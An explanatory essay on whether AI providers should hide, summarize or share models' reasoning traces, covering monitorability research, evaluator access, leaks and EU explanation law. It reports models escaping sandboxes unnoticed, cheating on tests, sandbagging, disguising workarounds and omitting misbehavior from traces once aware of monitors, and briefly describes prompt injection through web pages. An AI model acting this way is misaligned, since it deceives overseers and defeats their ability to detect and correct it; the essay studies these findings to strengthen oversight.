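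In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions. These results don't show how many more escapes the monitor would have caught if it had also read the models' reasoning.

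By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In two evaluations, this was because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, it was because Astra was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that could read the reasoning trace still did substantially better than those that couldn't.

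### Who loses the trace

The provider can still monitor reasoning that it hides from users. OpenAI's internal monitors read full traces, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a similar system now covers all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers.

A user loses a way to check what an answer was based on. If a patient lists symptoms, mentions the diagnosis they suspect and gets the same diagnosis back, the model may have reached it from the symptoms or may just have gone along with the patient. One of Guan and colleagues' evaluations covers this situation.

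Asking a model about its reasoning is a poor substitute for reading its trace. In another OpenAI experiment, researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors got more information from the reply and the reasoning behind it than from the reply alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that models disclose less in their answers to users than in their traces.

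A business that gives an agent access to its systems loses a chance to catch problems early. If an attacker has planted instructions in a web page, they may appear in the agent's trace before the agent acts on them. Without the trace, the business might notice only when the agent sends a file to a stranger. The provider's monitors might catch this, but they check for misbehavior in general and probably don't cover the business's own rules, such as which customer records the agent may use for which purpose.

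Outside researchers lose the ability to compare models, and so does OpenAI when it studies other companies' models. Guan and colleagues left out the Claude 4 models and the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series because their APIs return only summaries of the reasoning. From Anthropic they could test only the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces were the least informative in the comparison. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data so that others could repeat the measurements. But a researcher with ordinary API access can't use it to find out whether newer Claude models have more informative traces.

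Hiding a model's reasoning removes evidence from every stage of oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. It describes the reasoning trace as the most informative signal that monitors currently have.

### Can a summary replace the trace?

A summary would be enough for overseers if it preserved the signs of misbehavior, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Guan and colleagues compared traces, actions and both together, but not summaries.

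The closest result is from Algaba and colleagues (2026), cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They measured how much summaries and traces helped a reader predict whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's capability and access to the original prompt, so no single figure describes how useful a summary is. Predicting whether an answer is correct is also a different task from detecting whether it is dishonest.

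Summaries seem likely to lose important evidence. When a model tries to fix a program, its 6,000-token reasoning trace might contain a single remark that the fix only makes the tests pass and leaves the fault in place. A summary that described the fix but omitted this remark could be reasonable for a busy user and still be useless to an overseer.

A summary also depends on the wording of the trace. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code reorganization, and monitors had more trouble recognizing it. A summarizer of Astra's traces would see only this milder wording, and paraphrasing could soften it further.

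A summary could be clearer than the trace. AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style and uses phrases whose meaning is sometimes unclear. A summarizer with the right context could explain these phrases, but the reader could not check the explanation.

Summaries can also fail to arrive. According to the system card, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing when AISI ran it on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI plans to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber evaluations, and warned that gaps like this could undermine the monitoring. If a model revealed a harmful plan in only one randomly chosen step of the worst-affected runs, the chance that a summary of that step existed would be only 20%.

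Providers could measure the loss fairly easily, because they have both the full traces and the summaries that customers receive. They could run the same monitor on the same tasks with each and compare the g-mean² scores.

### Does hiding traces protect them?

OpenAI argued in 2024 that hiding reasoning traces removes a reason to train them to look acceptable, and that such training could teach a model to conceal misbehavior.

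Suppose a model is being trained with reinforcement learning on a programming task it can't solve honestly. It earns one point for passing the tests, and the developer subtracts two points if its reasoning trace mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Points for the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Doesn't cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

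Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning therefore favors cheating without mentioning it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes two examples. When Baker and colleagues penalized bad reasoning in 2025, their model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks while its traces looked harmless. McCarthy and colleagues penalized specific strings of text, and their model began to encode its reasoning.

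Guan and colleagues' experiments suggest that broad training pressure on a model's reasoning traces harms monitorability more than narrow pressure does. They rewarded one model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the traces became very short. They penalized another model for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating on tasks, and its monitorability fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that these topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect.

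All of these experiments tested training on traces, not publishing them. Publishing traces does this kind of harm only if it leads the developer to train on them, and the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that it doesn't have to. DeepSeek, which publishes its traces, did reward R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, partly to make it easier to read, but that reward gave the model no incentive to hide anything.

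Training can still shape reasoning traces when they are hidden. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that training on final answers can also change the traces, and that one of OpenAI's safety-training methods includes a step that rewards particular content in them. In 2026, they described OpenAI's aim as avoiding "strong optimization pressure" on traces, which doesn't rule out weaker pressure.

A model might also write less simply because it has learned that someone is reading. In one OpenAI test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its traces caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra about the monitor, it wrote far less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. In a test of sandbagging, the same kind of warning made no clear difference. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Haskins and colleagues found that training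 models on documents describing a monitor was enough to make them leave misbehavior out of their traces.

This supports Anthropic's worry that displaying traces could change them, but it's a weak reason to hide them from customers. A monitor read the traces in these experiments, and providers monitor traces even when customers can't see them. Google returns only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, yet 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. To avoid the effect altogether, a provider would also have to stop reading the traces.

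OpenAI calls the reasoning trace a "private space" in which training doesn't punish a model for its thoughts. OpenAI reads the traces itself, so by this account the protection comes from the lack of punishment and not from secrecy. The argument supports a rule against training on traces. Hiding traces from the public may make that rule easier to follow, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check compliance.

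### How much a full trace would tell an overseer

Even a full trace is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, but it is useful for oversight if it contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model doing long multiplication that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored traces on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both in October 2025.

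An overseer can still misread a trace in several ways. Part of it may be narration that the model adds after settling on an answer, which an overseer could mistake for the reason behind that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested this by cutting traces off at steps that seemed to play no real part in the reasoning. The final answer stayed correct, or improved, more often than after cuts at comparable steps in the same traces.

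A trace can also contain invalid reasoning when the answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that this happened often on school-level math and more often on harder problems, even though nobody was monitoring the model or putting pressure on its traces.

In its reasoning traces, Claude Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore not explain its behavior, and an investigator who accepted that explanation could mistake a serious failure for an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

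Success with one kind of monitoring also doesn't guarantee success with another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two case studies using open-weight models. In one, a monitor could tell when a hint attributed to an authority had changed the model's answer. In the other, which involved security flaws in software, the monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result, even though it had the correct answer for reference.

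Astra's traces are less informative than its predecessor's in several ways. The table combines results from AISI and OpenAI, all published in the system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of math problems it can solve without written reasoning, in time a strong student would need | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows instructions about what its trace may contain (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
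| The same, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16% | 61% |
| Sandbagging that a monitor detects from the trace, when the model has instructions to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

In its December report, AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon for math without written reasoning is about 40 minutes. AISI cautions that this estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and found that the figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 15 minutes would be several times Sol's result.

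Earlier in 2026, OpenAI called it reassuring that reasoning models struggled to control their traces. That reassurance is much weaker with Astra. However, the last three rows measure what the models can do under instruction, not how often they hide anything in normal use. In tests without such instructions, Astra's traces were still less informative than Sol's, mainly because they were shorter and more often almost empty. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

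Traces remain useful when a task takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI asked both models to secretly solve difficult math problems while working on software. It chose problems that Astra couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. A monitor with access to everything always noticed when Astra solved one. A monitor with the same access also caught every successful attack on the decoy system.

Sandbagging is different because it may involve no suspicious action, only a wrong answer. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Outsiders lose most from not seeing the trace in these cases, but this is also where Astra's trace is least dependable. After Astra's release, Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The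 Stack.

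## Can overseers see the reasoning while competitors cannot?

Overseers can largely see the reasoning while competitors cannot. Since 2025, OpenAI has let outside evaluators read hidden reasoning traces under confidentiality agreements, and an evaluator needs far less access than a large copying campaign does. But the public then has to trust a few evaluators, whose reports the developers can often edit.

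There are four main arrangements between publishing every trace and showing traces to nobody outside the company.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | What could leak | Who gets no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider monitors its own traces | The provider checks its own models | Traces, through staff or a flaw in the service | Everyone outside the company |
| Evaluators and government institutes read raw traces | Outsiders check the provider's models | Stored traces and access keys | Customers, most researchers and the public |
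| Vetted researchers read raw traces | Researchers check the models and the evaluators' findings | The same, from more places | Researchers whom the provider doesn't know or trust |
| The provider runs a monitor and returns only its verdict | Customers check the agents they use | A little information per verdict | Anyone who wants to check the verdict |

Monitoring by the provider adds the least risk of copying, because the reasoning traces never leave the company. But outsiders learn only what the provider chooses to tell them. For example, OpenAI's monitoring found incidents inside the company involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, knew about them because OpenAI shared them.

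### What evaluators have read

METR's access to OpenAI's reasoning traces is the best-documented example of overseer access. METR analyzed traces from GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces through the API in June 2026.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

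The public also sees less of the reasoning traces than METR does. Sato, who worked on METR's public report on GPT-5, said that METR removed some longer extracts from the report but that the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, says he may have read as much reasoning from leading models as anyone in the world, through Apollo's work with OpenAI and others. He reads broadly to understand how the models reason about their tasks, not only to find misbehavior.

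Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 13 assessments between January 2025 and July 2026. Nine covered OpenAI models, three covered Anthropic models and one covered Meta's Muse Spark. None covered models from Google or xAI. The list doesn't specify which assessments included raw traces.

The UK AI Security Institute must also have had reasoning traces from GPT-6 Astra, since it tested how well the model could control them, but it relied on summaries for its long cyberattack simulations.

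### What evaluators couldn't establish

An evaluator can't learn from reading a trace whether training taught the model to leave things out of it. OpenAI told METR that training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the traces, but called its evidence weak. If OpenAI's assurance had been wrong, the lack of such signs would have been very little evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging.

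METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. It also sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might be better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that determining which is true requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide.

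Apollo Research also argues that traces aren't enough and that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine and change a model's internal calculations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, sometimes without mentioning the test in its trace. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't say in its list whether limited access was the reason.

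These complaints fit a wider pattern. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has gone further by bringing evaluators into its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

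Under terms reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks, although Anthropic invited METR and banks can't choose their regulators.

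METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a redaction right can matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced for the METR team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

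Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply equally to reasoning traces, although that report wasn't about them. An evaluator can protect a company's secrets and still tell the public what it concluded, but the public can't then check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

Evaluators can at least check what a developer redacts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR (2026) then discussed the report's argument and what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

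### What could leak from an evaluator

If an evaluator holds raw traces, someone could steal them from the evaluator too. METR (2026) limits this risk by letting only the researchers on a particular evaluation generate or read a non-public model's output. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is.

In May 2026, an error in METR's public website for viewing test records exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it included some sensitive data, a category that covers hidden reasoning and output from private models. METR (2026) believes nobody took any of it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, while attackers who had been probing METR's systems apparently missed it.

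A stolen access key could be worse than a stolen database, because the thief could generate new traces. In March, someone stole a METR key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often produce heavy traffic, and the key had no spending limit. At Claude Opus 4's launch price, that amount would buy 8 billion tokens, or about 1.3 million traces of typical DeepSeek-R1 length. The stolen key gave no access to hidden reasoning, but METR also holds keys that do. Strictly limiting how many traces each key can produce would therefore protect the provider more than limiting how many the evaluator may store.

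### How far volume separates oversight from copying

An evaluator might read 2,000 reasoning traces. Student models have trained on anywhere from a thousand examples to several hundred thousand, and Anthropic says Alibaba alone made 151 million exchanges with Claude. A provider could let the evaluator read that many traces and still block a campaign as large as the one Anthropic describes.

However, the numbers overlap at the lower end. Since 1,000 well-chosen traces have been enough to improve a student, 2,000 leaked ones could be useful to a copier. They would probably be less useful than 2,000 chosen for training, because many would come from tests of cheating or deception rather than from varied, difficult problems. But some evaluators test long programming and security tasks, for which OpenAI found exact traces particularly valuable.

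Counting traces can also be misleading because they vary so much in length. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it ran an automated monitor over 385 runs and allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. If each run contained just 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total would be 38.5 million tokens, about the same as 6,300 typical R1 traces.

Evaluators may also need more than 2,000 traces, because some misbehavior is rare. By the formula used earlier for pass@k, a random sample of 2,000 gives an evaluator an 86% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 traces, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer behavior would take about 300,000 traces, as many as a large distillation project might use. Tests designed to provoke the behavior can reduce this number, but a model may recognize such tests.

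The volume of reasoning collected distinguishes oversight from the largest copying campaigns, but not from small-scale copying. Protection against small-scale copying depends on where the traces are kept and who can take them away. Evaluators could do most of their reading on the provider's computers, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows, and leave with their findings.

### Vetted researchers

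One evaluator's findings are hard to trust if nobody else can repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If vetted university researchers had the traces, they could repeat an evaluation and study questions that evaluators don't have time for before a release.

Each additional group would also hold traces or keys that someone could steal, and few universities have METR's security. Providers could reduce this risk by having researchers work on the providers' own systems.

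Choosing the researchers is harder. A provider would have good reason to refuse someone who also works for a competitor, but it could use the same power to exclude a critic. An outside body could choose instead, but the provider would then have to trust that body's judgment. Either way, independent researchers and those in countries the provider doesn't serve would probably have the most trouble getting access.

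### Verdicts without traces

A customer with an AI agent usually needs to know whether the agent is about to do something wrong, but may not need its whole reasoning trace. The provider could run a monitor on its own servers, let the customer set rules for it, and return only "allowed" or "suspicious". Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe how a monitor can also prevent harm by intervening when the trace expresses a concerning intention, before the model acts on it.

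An automated monitor can detect some kinds of behavior from a model's reasoning trace. METR (2025) gave models problems along with clues to the answers. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for the monitor to tell that it had used the clue.

A monitor's yes-or-no verdict gives a copier at most one bit of information. If each token in a trace contains about two bits that a reader couldn't have predicted, a 6,100-token trace contains about 12,000 bits, so 10,000 verdicts would reveal less than one trace. A copier would learn more if the monitor explained its verdicts or answered any question the customer asked about the trace. Someone trying to misuse the model could also learn from the verdicts which requests raise an alarm, so the provider would need to watch for repeated attempts.

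The customer can't tell whether a verdict is right, or even whether the provider ran the monitor. An evaluator with access to raw traces could test the monitor on known cases of misbehavior and publish how many it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Customers would then know how reliable the verdicts are without seeing any reasoning.

### Explanations required by law

In some cases, European law gives people a right to an explanation even if it involves a trade secret. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The customer and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about how much information this required.

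The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to get a result from the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that the company might satisfy the rule by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

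Austrian law generally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected any such blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. As with an evaluator, a third party reads the secret material, but here that third party, rather than the company, decides what to disclose.

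The right to an explanation of an automated decision is of little use for copying a classifier. One counterfactual explanation can reveal a simple linear rule, but people can only ask about decisions concerning themselves, so a copier couldn't use the right to get explanations for thousands of invented applicants.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already provide one. People can use it when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring or hiring, significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

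Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, people probably can't rely on it before then.

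Neither rule mentions reasoning traces, but both could apply if a lender used a language model to refuse a loan. The lender would have to explain the refusal, but it may have only the model provider's summary of the reasoning. It could still rerun the model with a different income or debt and report what changed, without needing the trace. Thousands of words of reasoning would hardly be a concise explanation, and they might not include the real reason for the refusal. The Court's ruling therefore gives applicants a strong claim to an explanation but only a weak claim to the trace itself.

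The EU's rules for evaluators come closer to requiring access to traces. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could argue that summaries are enough.

### The case for publishing traces

Publishing every trace would avoid most of these trust problems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR ran without either company's involvement. Anyone who doubted the results could run the same open models and read the same kind of traces. METR accepts no payment from the American companies whose models it evaluates before release, but it depends on them for access, which they can refuse next time.

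Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also gives a reason to publish. She thinks it is too early to rely on auditors to verify that a company is safe, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that nobody can develop good standards if the evidence stays private and everyone has to rely on someone's judgment. She is writing about evidence of risk in general, but traces are a good example. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A second or third team might well reach a different conclusion from such evidence.

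The main objection to publishing the traces is that competitors would get the same text for free. Full traces had an advantage over summaries in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, and publication would give that advantage to anyone, including people who want to misuse a copy. Some traces also contain private data or dangerous details. Publication also wouldn't answer METR's question about how the company trained the model, because the traces alone can't show that.

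These objections are strong against publishing every trace from a leading model, but much weaker against publishing a sample. An evaluator could choose a few hundred traces that support or cast doubt on its conclusions, remove private and dangerous material, and publish the rest in full. A copier would gain little from so few traces, especially if they came from tests of honesty rather than difficult math or security work. The evaluator would have to choose the sample, because a company could pick traces that made its model look good.
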